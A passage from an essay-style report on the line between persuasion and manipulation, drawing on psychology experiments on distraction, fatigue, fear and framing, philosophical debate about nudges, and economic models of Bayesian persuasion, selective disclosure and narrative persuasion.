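- She can talk only about the evidence and ignore what changing his mind would cost him, which is insensitive.
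- She can tell him that he believes it because his friends do, which is uncivil, because it denies that he reached his view by thinking.
- She can quietly take his friendships into account, for instance by getting someone from his church to present the same figures. Marshall compares this to pulling "psychological puppet strings", and counts it as manipulation.

Marshall describes himself as in favour of political persuasion, but he claims that even justified persuasion can leave something to apologise for. Some facts remove the disrespect, as when the other person has rationally agreed, with full understanding, to persuasion by any means. Other facts only outweigh it, so if Nora lied to her brother to prevent a disaster, she might be right to do so and still owe him an apology.

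The argument's strength depends on the psychological evidence behind it, which Marshall treats with care. He warns that many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate, though one large replication did find that social identity affects how people evaluate evidence. He also cites research by Alexander Coppock in which information slightly shifted people's political views whatever side they were on. Coppock took care to avoid cues about group identity in these studies.

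That last detail makes Nora's third option look better than Marshall suggests. If reminders of whose side people are on make it harder for them to weigh evidence, then finding a messenger from her brother's church may remove an obstacle to his judgement, much as Michael's flat voice does for Rachel. By the judgement criterion, Nora exploits her brother's loyalty only if she expects the messenger to persuade him without his looking at the figures. Marshall calls this option manipulation because it is covert, so Nora could also avoid that objection by telling her brother why she asked that person to speak to him.

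Her first option seems even less serious. Ignoring what someone would lose by changing his mind may be unkind, but it isn't a misuse of his judgement. We can regret the unkindness without concluding that evidence is a dubious way to influence people.

### Dismissing other people's choices

There is also a political reason to be wary of the subject. Skwire accuses Akerlof and Shiller of a bad inference. As she reads them, the two economists see a purchase that looks irrational to them, conclude that only manipulation could explain it, and so no longer have to ask why the buyer wanted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it would be ironic, and unjust, to use people's autonomy as a reason to dismiss their autonomous choices.

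An accusation of manipulation can also be unfair to the person accused. Patricia Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation to women, at least where women can't pursue their ends openly. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that prisoners' manipulative behaviour may be a normal response to losing their freedom. A guard has less need to manipulate, since he can give orders.

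The judgement criterion partly guards against the inference Skwire describes, because it defines manipulation by what the influence did, not by what the receiver chose. If a client picks the fund that charges 2% after seeing and understanding both fees, his choice is no evidence that anyone manipulated him, however foolish it looks. If the adviser hid the fee, she exploited his ignorance even if the fund performs well. People will still be tempted to infer manipulation from choices they dislike, particularly when they can't observe the influence.

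### How much of the criterion survives

Of all these cases, Michael's advice to Rachel is the most serious challenge to the criterion. If he manipulated her, then a manipulator needn't harm anyone's judgement or take advantage of its limits, and the criterion fails as a definition of manipulation. Tsai and Marshall show that an influence can fully engage someone's judgement and still give her grounds for complaint. A defender of the criterion should therefore claim only that such an influence isn't manipulative, not that it is legitimate in every respect.

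Ackerman and Cohen mainly argue that there is no sharp boundary between persuasion and manipulation, which makes the criterion a matter of degree, as it already was in Sunstein's version. An adviser who talks for ten minutes after her client starts yawning exploits his tiredness less than one who deliberately waits for the third hour, but there is no particular minute at which one case becomes the other.

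Gibert and Buss leave this way of sorting influences mostly intact but limit what follows from it. A father can exploit his daughter's wish to be grown up without wronging her, and a manipulated person may be as autonomous as anyone else. Skwire warns against inferring too much from people's choices. So if an inspector shows that a delivery charge revealed late in an online checkout exploits customers' reluctance to start again, the shop should have to justify it. But to show that the shop wronged those customers, the inspector may also need to consider what the charge cost them and what shoppers expect of checkout pages.

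## Attention, fatigue, fear and status: when they impair judgement and when they inform it

An adviser who wants her client to overlook a fee can distract him, rush him or catch him when he is tired, so that he examines her proposal less closely. She can also give him something misleading to examine. Fear, framing and status each add to what he takes into account, and what they add may or may not fit the facts. A tired client may fail to notice that an argument is bad, while a frightened client may be thinking very hard, and whether his fear misleads him depends on how likely a market crash is.

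### Strong arguments and weak ones

Much of the research on scrutiny uses the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. As McKenna (2025) summarises it in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, people who are motivated and able to assess a proposal tend to weigh its merits. Otherwise they use a quicker method, such as supporting whatever their party supports. They think harder when an issue matters to them, when they expect to have to justify their view, when they have mixed feelings, and when they have time. An influencer can change several of these conditions, for example by calling a decision a formality or saying that the offer ends at five o'clock.

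Researchers use the argument-strength test to find out whether people are weighing merits. They vary the strength of the arguments, and if weak ones work as well as strong ones, the influence does not depend on the quality of the reasons. Suppose an adviser makes a strong case for a fund to 100 rested clients and a weak case to another 100, and 70 accept the strong case while 30 accept the weak one. She then tries both cases on clients in the third hour of a meeting, and 50 out of 100 accept each. The tired clients are no easier to persuade on average, since half of each group accepts, but their answers no longer depend on how good her case is.

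In 1976 Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock published two such experiments in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. Students listened to a recorded message about tuition fees while noting marks that flashed on a screen. The researchers varied how often the marks appeared and whether the arguments were strong or weak. The more distracted the students were, the more they agreed with weak arguments and the less they agreed with strong ones.

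Distraction seems to have interrupted the students' thinking rather than simply making them gullible. Without it, they would mostly have objected to the weak arguments and mostly agreed with the strong ones. An adviser with a good case therefore has a reason to want her client's full attention. If she seems to prefer him distracted, that is some evidence that her case is weak.

The test can show that thinking made a difference without showing that the thinking was good. Researchers in this tradition usually call an argument strong if it produces mainly favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully, and careful people can still be wrong. McKenna adds that someone may weigh every argument in a message but give them all too much weight because he likes the conclusion. Such a person might pass the test, since he still prefers the better arguments, and end up far more convinced than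 he should be.

### What tiredness does

In *Sleep Deprivation and False Confessions* (2016), Steven Frenda and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to sign a false confession after a night without sleep. Their 88 participants did computer tasks over several sessions and were repeatedly warned that pressing the Escape key would destroy the study's data. In the last session, half slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a summary of their actions that falsely said they had pressed the key in an earlier session. At the first request, 18% of the rested participants signed, compared with 50% of those who had not slept.

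This is good evidence that sleep loss makes people readier to sign something false. It is weaker evidence that sleep loss makes them worse at telling true accusations from false ones, because nobody in the study faced a true one. If tired people also sign more true statements, they may just be more compliant. Taking advantage of this would still be wrong, since a confession is poor evidence of guilt if the person would have signed whatever was on the page. But signing in the laboratory had much milder consequences than confessing to the police would, so the percentages may not apply to interrogations.

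According to a popular theory, tired people give in because willpower is a limited supply that runs down with use. In an experiment that Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998, students who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students who were allowed the chocolate. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations.

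The theory has done badly since then. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it on more than 2,000 people with the same procedure, and the average effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported an effect of 0.06 from a similar project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. Some defenders of the theory reply that the tasks in such projects are too short or too easy to tire anyone. That may be true, but then we have little reason to believe in the effect for the short tasks that made the theory famous.

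None of this casts doubt on the effects of a night without sleep. It does mean we shouldn't object to a sales pitch in the third hour of a meeting on the grounds that the first two hours have used up the client's willpower. A simpler objection is that he wants to go home and has stopped listening carefully. An inspector could check this by comparing how often clients turn down bad funds early and late in meetings.

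### When fear fits the danger

Fear can be accurate or inaccurate in roughly the way a belief can. It is accurate when it is in proportion to how likely the danger is and how bad it would be for the person. If there is a one in ten chance that a fund will lose half its value within a year, a client who needs the money next spring to buy a house has good reason to be afraid, while a client who won't touch it for thirty years has much less reason.

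But a fear in proportion to the danger may still not support what the influencer proposes. If the fund charging 0.5% and the fund charging 2% hold much the same shares, a crash will hit both about equally. The adviser may have frightened the house buyer by the right amount without giving him any reason to move his money to the more expensive fund. He needs to know whether moving would make him safer, and fear makes this question easy to forget.

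*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, is the largest review of the evidence, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Messages designed to frighten had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person who saw a frightening message above about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger. The researchers found no conditions in which frightening people backfired.

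These results show that fear influences people, but not that it does so only when it should. Much of the research is about health, where the dangers are usually real, so someone who responded to every frightening message would have done quite well. Researchers could adapt the argument-strength test by describing a serious danger and a trivial one equally vividly, then seeing whether people respond more to the serious one. The finding about effective action is mildly encouraging, since people should care whether an action would help. But they were responding to being *told* that it would, and the adviser can easily claim that the more expensive fund offers protection.

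The philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby objects to calling all such tactics manipulation, because the word prejudges whether they are wrong. In *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012), she calls them "nonargumentative influence" instead. She says that some of these influences, such as defaults and framing, bypass reasoning, often without the receiver noticing. She classes appeals to emotion, desire and social pressure, which people usually do notice, as countering reasoning. This second label slightly misdescribes fear, and she concedes that emotions don't always lead people away from their reasoned conclusions.

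She doesn't think either label settles what is permissible. We should ask whether the influence blocks or burdens any options, whether the receiver knows about it and how it works, and how the receiver feels or would feel about it. We also need to know what the receiver can reasonably expect from this influencer, and whether the influence would damage their relationship.

One of her examples is graphic warnings on cigarette packets. She guesses that most people would accept them, and thinks a government agency could hardly argue with every smoker. She also points out that the warnings counter advertising that doesn't rely on argument either. As with Hanna's picture of the lung, this last point supports the agency's case only if smokers end up giving the risk its due weight, and a frightening picture may make them overestimate it. The agency can check by asking smokers how dangerous they think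 cigarettes are.

In another of her cases, two doctors each show a patient a vivid film of what could happen without surgery. One humbly thinks the film will help his patient appreciate the consequences. The other thinks his patient is an idiot who couldn't follow an explanation. Each patient senses what his doctor thinks of him. Blumenthal-Barby objects only to the second doctor's conduct, because it damages the patient's trust. The film may inform both patients equally well, so her objection concerns disrespect rather than an effect on judgement. It would be different if the second patient were so humiliated that he stopped asking questions.

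### Ninety survivors or ten deaths

Framing is a better test case than fear in one respect, because researchers can hold the facts completely fixed. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues did this in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*. They asked patients, doctors and graduate students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some of them read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage:

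| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read how many would have died, which was 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's later summary of the results, 18% of those who read about survivors chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected experienced doctors no less than patients.

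Either treatment could be a sensible choice. Surgery is more dangerous at first but gives a better chance of living five years, and people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh the two. But each set of figures can be worked out from the other, so a difference in information can't explain the gap of 26 percentage points between the groups. The gap also doesn't show which group chose better, since the survival figures may have made people too casual about dying on the operating table, or the mortality figures may have made them too worried about it.

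A surgeon can use survival figures rather than death rates to make consent more likely. Blumenthal-Barby would ask whether the patient would accept this if she learned of it, but notes that the answer may depend on how the patient is told. She may object if she hears that her surgeon chose the figures to get her consent, but may not if she hears that the surgeon didn't want to frighten her and thought the operation suited her values. This makes her reaction a poor test of whether the surgeon acted properly.

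Comparisons of risk create a similar problem. In another of Blumenthal-Barby's examples, a doctor wants a patient at high risk of breast cancer to take a preventive drug. The doctor tells the patient how her risk compares with other women's, knowing that comparisons impress people more than absolute figures. Suppose most women have a 1 in 100 chance of developing the disease over some period, and the patient has a 3 in 100 chance. Her risk is three times as high as theirs, or two percentage points higher, but only the second figure gives her much idea of how much the drug could help her.

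The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has worked on teaching patients and doctors to use absolute risks. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality, though not to nudging as such. He argues that this justification blames only individual minds, ignores the institutions that take advantage of them, and wrongly suggests that educating people is pointless. If a patient is confused by the comparison with other women, the person who chose to give her only that comparison is partly at fault.

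### Experts and people with titles

Most of us cannot check a cardiologist's advice about our hearts, but we are more likely to be right if we take it. Deferring to her makes sense because she knows the subject, the advice falls within it, and she has no strong motive to mislead us. A title is only evidence of these things. "Doctor" is good evidence that someone knows about hearts but almost none that she knows about fund charges. "Senior wealth consultant" may not be evidence of any expertise, because an employer can give that title to someone who has none.

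Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman showed in 1981 that people can rely on a source's status instead of scrutinising its arguments. They told students that their university was considering a compulsory examination before graduation. Some students thought it might start the following year, others in ten years' time, when it couldn't affect them. The proposal came either from a commission led by a Princeton professor or from a high-school class, and the arguments for it were either strong or weak. Students who might have to sit the examination were influenced mainly by the arguments, while the others were influenced mainly by the proposal's source.

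The unaffected students had some reason to defer to the commission, which probably knew more about examinations than a school class, and little reason to spend effort on the question. But deferring made them easy to exploit, since a prestigious body could have persuaded them almost as well with weak arguments as with strong ones. An influencer who tells people that a decision hardly matters may be getting them to rely on her title rather than her arguments.

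In a hospital experiment on the influence of titles, published by Charles Hofling and colleagues in 1966, a man telephoned nurses on their wards, introduced himself as a doctor they didn't know, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave the maximum dose as 10 milligrams. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set off to give the drug before an observer stopped them. The capsules were harmless. A doctor usually has a good reason for an instruction, but the nurses had no evidence that the caller was a doctor, and the label was evidence that the dose was too high.

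Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. In their study, the nurses knew the drug well and could consult their colleagues as they normally would, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The two studies differed in several ways, including the decade, so we can't be sure what caused the change. One plausible explanation is that the nurses in the second study could weigh the doctor's authority against what they and their colleagues knew. If so, letting people ask someone else may be enough to protect them from false doctors, without teaching them to distrust real ones.

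Status can cause trouble even when the person who holds it has relevant knowledge and good arguments. McKenna imagines a patient, Craig, whose doctor strongly favours a particular device for his chronic condition and argues for it well and at length. The doctor doesn't have the condition and can't say much about what it's like to live with the device. He also decides which treatments Craig can get. Like Tsai, McKenna thinks pressing good arguments in such a setting can infringe someone's autonomy. The judgement criterion explains at least part of this. If Craig is reluctant to contradict the doctor who controls his treatment, he may not mention the inconvenience that only he knows about, and both of them will then decide with less information.

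### The case that these influences are reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that nudges typically give people reasons, and that both supporters and opponents of nudging are wrong to think it bypasses reasoning. This contradicts the report's assumption so far that framing and defaults work regardless of the facts.

Levy's argument starts from the claim that a mental process is reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to considerations for or against something, whether or not the person is conscious of it. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* he suggests a similar standard: a process is part of reasoning when it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Giving more weight to what a reliable person says probably meets this standard.

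Levy then argues that many nudges are implicit recommendations. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, the staff can reasonably infer that the employer thinks most people should join. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90 out of 100 patients survive an operation may be recommending it. It is often rational to follow a recommendation, such as for a dish in a restaurant, even if one would otherwise have chosen something else. So a patient who responds to the surgeon's choice of words may be responding to evidence about what the surgeon thinks.

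Levy thinks even the advantage that candidates get from being first on a ballot fits this picture. Voters treat the top position as a recommendation, which is a mistake because officials assign positions by lot or alphabetically, but the process behind the mistake usually works. He notes that the effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people stop relying on the order when they have better information.

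Tired and distracted people rely more on defaults and other shortcuts, which seems to show that shortcuts are a substitute for reasoning. Levy replies that a tired person is temporarily less expert than usual, and so ought to give other people's opinions more weight.

Levy's best example is a study in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked what they would do. When nobody had ordered a scan, 54% said they would order one. When they were told that a scan was already on order, 71% said they would let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as a bias towards leaving things as they are, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy thinks the specialists were right to treat another doctor's decision as evidence.

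That is a reasonable interpretation, but the study can't confirm it. Researchers could tell some specialists that an experienced colleague had ordered the scan and others that the computer system had added it automatically. If fewer cancelled when a colleague had ordered it, the specialists would be using the order as evidence. If equally many cancelled either way, a tendency to leave things alone would be the better explanation.

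### How far the case goes

McKenna accepts Levy's account of pension defaults but doubts that it covers every nudge. Some airports put a picture of a fly in their urinals, which gives men something to aim at and reduces the mess. The picture isn't a recommendation or a reason to think that mess is bad. It just makes one kind of behaviour more likely. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, describes nudging as steering people without giving them reasons, and considers using it to get people who ignore evidence to form true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

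Another objection is that Levy's defence may prove too much. Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, considers it alongside a defence by Andreas Schmidt. Schmidt holds that people decide rationally when their way of deciding reliably serves their ends in their kind of environment. On this view, a prison canteen that puts the healthiest food at eye level can make prisoners more rational, because their habit of picking whatever they notice then serves them better.

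Douglas then imagines a canteen so cool that the prisoners drink too little. The staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air, and some prisoners who wouldn't have drunk any water now take a cup. Thirst normally serves people's ends too, so by Schmidt's standard the spray improves the prisoners' rationality. Douglas argues that the most plausible version of Levy's defence also extends to some interventions like this. Most people would think that drugging prisoners without their consent fails to treat them as rational agents, even if the staff announce it. Either they are wrong, or these defences of nudging don't show that nudges treat people as rational.

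One possible difference is that people can discount a recommendation if they distrust whoever makes it. A prisoner who thinks the kitchen is trying to get rid of old fruit can ignore what is at eye level. He can also refuse the water, but distrusting the staff won't make him less thirsty. This helps Levy with nudges that people can see and interpret, such as the pension default, but not with nudges that work on people who would reject them if they knew who was behind them.

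A nudge that engages someone's reasoning can still be harmful, as Levy accepts. He says that a bad default undermines people's autonomy by giving them a bad reason, much as a lie does. Geoff Keeling objected that even nudges designed to make people more receptive to evidence fail to respect autonomy. Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges *may* threaten autonomy in some uses and circumstances. That weaker claim is enough for the judgement criterion. For example, a client who follows a sensible rule of trusting his adviser when he is tired is reasoning, but his adviser exploits that reasoning if she waits until he is tired because her bonus depends on selling the more expensive fund.

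McKenna's defence of rhetoric is more modest than Levy's, and I think more successful where it applies. He distinguishes how people are persuaded from whether they respond rationally. A film about factory farming may give viewers reasons to think factory farming is wrong by showing them what happens, even if it states no argument. They can respond to those reasons as rationally as they would to a list of premises.

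He says something similar about framing by values. Suppose a conservative ignores evidence about climate change because he associates it with attacks on capitalism. A speaker who presents the problem as an opportunity for business to innovate may, like Nora's messenger from her brother's church, remove an obstacle to his judgement. If the conservative then changes his mind because of the evidence, he does so rationally. McKenna grants that open discussion of many relevant reasons may give the conservative a better understanding of the issue.

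Researchers could test whether this happens in a particular case by giving some conservatives good evidence and others poor evidence, both framed as a business opportunity. If the framing only removes an obstacle, the good evidence should be more convincing. If both are equally convincing, the audience is probably responding to the flattering picture of business, and the framing has replaced one obstacle with another.

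### If the facts were different

This suggests asking of any tactic whether it would work equally well if the facts were different. An honest comparison of two funds' fees would favour the other fund if the fees were reversed. A story about a market crash can be just as frightening when the danger is slight. Pressing a proposal in the third hour works at least as well for a bad fund as for a good one, and Petty, Wells and Brock's results suggest it probably works better.

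The facts can affect a choice through the person who makes it or through the person who influences it. Suppose a patient follows her surgeon's recommendation without understanding it, and would have followed the opposite recommendation too. If the surgeon recommends operations only when they are likely to help, the patient's choice still depends on the facts, because different facts would have led to different advice. The same argument can defend pension defaults that an employer chooses for the employees' benefit. But if an adviser recommends whatever pays her a bonus, the facts can affect the choice only through the client's own judgement, so tiring or frightening him is much more serious.

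The question is only whether the influence connects the receiver's choice with the facts that matter to it. Anna would get a bad result because she overrated the danger of a crash, but she was sincere, so a bad result doesn't prove that anyone is a manipulator. A good result doesn't excuse everything either, since the doctor who despises his patient would get one for showing the patient a helpful film.

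A client who notices that he is tired or alarmed can tell his adviser that he'll decide in the morning, then see whether the fund still looks attractive. The adviser may have a legitimate reason to hurry him, since some prices do change overnight. But if the fund will be on sale tomorrow on the same terms and she still insists on a signature tonight, he should wonder whether she expects him to find a problem with it after a night's sleep.

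## How true statements can exploit someone who knows less

Sleeping on the decision helps the client weigh only what he has already heard. If his adviser described the expensive fund accurately but left out the 2% fee, he still won't know about the fee in the morning. Unlike Al, who gave Bianca false evidence of a bomb, the adviser has said nothing false. She has only chosen which truths her client hears. Whether that is legitimate depends a good deal on what he understands about how she chose them.

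### A prosecutor who designs the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether an influencer can gain by persuading a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what the influencer is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. Before seeing any evidence, both the prosecutor and the judge put the probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the result honestly.

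With no investigation, the judge acquits all of 100 defendants and is right about 70 of them. With a perfect test, she convicts the 30 guilty ones and is right every time. The prosecutor can do better for himself with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. This test flags 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people, so the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

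0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

and the judge convicts all 60.

No test could get him more than 60. A rational judge's beliefs after the test must average 0.3, her belief before it. If she ends up at 0.5 or above in a share *q* of cases, then 0.5*q* can't exceed 0.3, so *q* can't exceed 0.6.

The judge knows how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it. With the test, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is right about 70 people, the same number as before. She still makes 30 mistakes, but now she sends innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free. She minds these mistakes equally, so only the prosecutor benefits from the test.

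Many judges would mind convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose the judge thinks it three times as bad, so she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.75. The prosecutor's best test can then flag only 10 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. The judge convicts those 40 people and gets 90 verdicts right. By her own weighting she still gains nothing, because 10 wrongful convictions that count triple are as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals she would make without the test. But 20 fewer innocent people go to prison than when she convicted at 0.5, because the prosecutor had to offer her better evidence.

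### When the judge is wrong about the test

Now suppose the prosecutor uses a test that flags everyone, but the judge believes it flags only the guilty. In each case he truthfully reports that the test flagged the defendant. She convicts all 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, so she would have done much better to ignore him. A judge might become suspicious after a few dozen defendants, but a juror who serves once sees too few cases to notice the pattern.

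A real prosecutor would find it easier to hide how often he tested. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a test flags 9 in 10 guilty people and 2 in 10 innocent ones. If he tests each defendant once, the judge convicts 41 people and gets 83 verdicts right. But he might test each defendant up to five times, stop as soon as the test flags them, and report only the last result. If the test's errors are independent, it will flag practically all the guilty defendants and about 47 of the innocent ones. The judge thinks he tested each defendant once, so she convicts about 77 people and gets only about 53 verdicts right, even though every result she saw was genuine.

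| What the judge gets | Convictions | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test, which she understands | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best test, which she understands | 60 | 70 |
| A fairly good test, run once | 41 | 83 |
| The same test with hidden repeats | 77 | 53 |
| A test that flags everyone, which she thinks impartial | 100 | 30 |

The perfect test improves the judge's ability to reach the right verdict, and so does the fairly good one when the prosecutor runs it once. The test he prefers makes her no better or worse at this, as long as she understands it. He exploits her with the hidden repeats, because he relies on her not knowing something that would change how she reads the evidence. By the judgement criterion, then, he manipulates her only with the hidden repeats. We can still fairly object that a public prosecutor should have run the perfect test,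 since his job includes getting verdicts right, and we could make the same objection to an adviser who is supposed to serve her client. But failing to help the judge is different from taking advantage of her.

Counting right verdicts doesn't always show whether someone tried to exploit the judge. If 90 of the 100 defendants had been guilty, she would have convicted everyone without any evidence, so the test that flags everyone would not have reduced the number of right verdicts. But the prosecutor would still have been trying to profit from her misunderstanding.

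The model assumes that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he has it. This is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point to rules that enforce it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers listed it on a public register before enrolling anyone. A register of forensic tests would expose the hidden repeats, since anyone could compare the number of tests begun with the number reported.

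### Free information and the people it can hurt

A judge who understands the test cannot, on average, lose by hearing about it. This follows from a theorem David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. In his sense, one source of evidence is more informative than another if you could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) states that a fully rational decision-maker never expects a lower payoff from the more informative source, whatever she has to decide. Free information therefore never lowers her expected payoff.

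The simple reason is that she can always ignore it. More exactly, let V(μ) be the payoff she expects from her best action when her belief is μ. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line in μ, and V follows whichever line is highest, so V is convex. Her beliefs after the evidence average out to her prior belief μ₀, and therefore

E[V(μ)] ≥ V(μ₀).

This result holds only on average. An accurate report of a flag can still lead her to convict an innocent person she would otherwise have acquitted.

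The theorem also assumes a lot about her. Kamenica (2019) describes the decision-makers in these models as people who understand how information is generated and react to it rationally. The judge who doesn't know about the repeats lacks that understanding. Real people also need time and attention to absorb information, even when a bank gives them a 300-page prospectus for free, and they often give evidence the wrong weight.

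Giving a true report too much weight is more dangerous than giving it too little. In an example slightly adapted from Whitmeyer, someone thinks an investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. It gains 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so she should invest only if the probability of success is above 3/5. An unfavourable report would mean certain failure. A favourable one should raise her estimate to 9/16, which isn't enough, but she overreacts, raises it to 5/8 and invests. Out of 900 such investments, 800 would get a favourable report, and 450 of those would succeed. She would gain 9,000 on the successes and lose 10,500 on the 350 failures, whereas without any reports she would not have invested and would have lost nothing.

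If she had underreacted, she might have missed some good investments, but on average she couldn't have done worse than with no reports at all. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) concludes that someone who knows how an overreacting person changes her beliefs can make her expected loss as large as he likes, but can't exploit an underreacting person at all. The judge who doesn't know about the repeats is in effect overreacting, because a flag raises her estimate of the probability of guilt from 30% to 66% when it should only raise it to 39%.

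Whitmeyer shows that underreaction can sometimes be harmful. Someone who always moves only halfway to the right belief can do worse with a detailed report than with a cruder one, because the detail may split one convincing result into a strong result and a weaker one that she wrongly fails to act on. Still, a client who isn't sure how much to trust an adviser with a stake in the decision has some reason to err on the side of too little trust.

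### What silence should tell people

The prosecutor has to report his result, but an adviser can often keep quiet. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published models in which an influencer must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. They concluded that withholding information shouldn't help her.

Suppose funds charge 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%, in equal numbers, and every adviser can prove her fund's fee at no cost but can't lie about it. If clients assume that a silent adviser's fund charges the average, 1.25%, then advisers whose funds charge 0.5% or 1% will disclose their fees. The remaining funds charge 1.5% or 2%, so clients should now expect a silent adviser's fund to charge 1.75%. An adviser with a 1.5% fund then gains by disclosing its fee, and only those with 2% funds have any reason to stay silent. A client who isn't told the fee should therefore assume it is 2%, the highest.

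The argument works only if he knows that funds have fees, that the fees differ, and that his adviser could easily tell him hers. If he has never thought about fees, he doesn't notice that she has left anything out. He also has to follow the reasoning to its end. If he stops at the first step, he expects to pay 1,250 a year on 100,000 but pays 2,000.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction in a simple experimental game between senders, who had private information, and receivers. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

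The senders' expectations also matter ethically. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were right. They seem to have withheld information because they expected it to work, which is close to what the judgement criterion means by exploiting a limit.

People choosing a pension fund rarely get the repeated feedback that might have made those receivers warier. They may choose only two or three times in their lives, and returns vary so much from year to year that an extra charge of 1.5% is hard to notice. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a seller leaves information out. This would help with fees, since a regulator can tell everyone to ask about them, but it would help less with a drawback specific to one product.

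A client who reads too little into an adviser's silence is vulnerable because he tends to overreact to what she does say, although underreacting to the silence ought to be fairly safe by itself. If she knows ten facts about a fund and mentions only the three best, a client who doesn't consider what she left out will probably take those three as typical.

### Supplying the interpretation

Someone who can neither lie nor hide anything can still tell people what the facts mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give the example of an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. She knows that his first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before considering these results, she thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam stipulate that the same rate applies to all his startups, so the probability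 that the sixth succeeds is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 57%. The entrepreneur tells her that things changed after his second failure, so only the last three startups count. That would make the probability (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

In their model, she believes whichever story makes the known facts more likely. A single rate had a 1.7% chance of producing exactly this run of results, while a rate that changed after the second startup had an 8.3% chance. She accepts the false story because it makes the results about five times as likely.

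She forgets that the entrepreneur chose his turning point after seeing the results. He could have put it in any of four places, and he picked the one that fits best. If she averaged over all four, she would find that a changed rate fits the results only about 2.3 times as well as a constant one. If she also thought that only one entrepreneur in ten changes like this, she would put the probability that he had changed at about 20%.

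Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge a story but can't think of rival ones, and that they ignore both the storyteller's interests and his freedom to fit the story to the facts. This is a bleak picture of investors, but the main results broadly hold when the model allows receivers to be more sceptical of biased persuaders.

Even these receivers won't believe just anything. A story that fits the facts well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. Nobody could persuade you that one successful free throw shows a basketball player to be the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. False stories are most persuasive where results are largely random, as in financial markets. More data can even help the persuader, since a longer history gives him more places to claim a turning point.

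Interpretation can also help people. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the receiver into two parts. The first is the value of having the true interpretation instead of the one she started with. The second is the difference it makes to have the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one. A cardiologist who honestly explains a confusing scan gives her patient the first benefit without any loss from the second. The investor already had the right interpretation, so the entrepreneur could only harm her.

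Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested this kind of influence on people playing advisers and investors. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company that had changed its chief executive once. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the current executive. The adviser sent the investor a story about when the change had happened and how likely success was under each executive. Some advisers had an incentive to make the investor's estimate high, others low, and others accurate.

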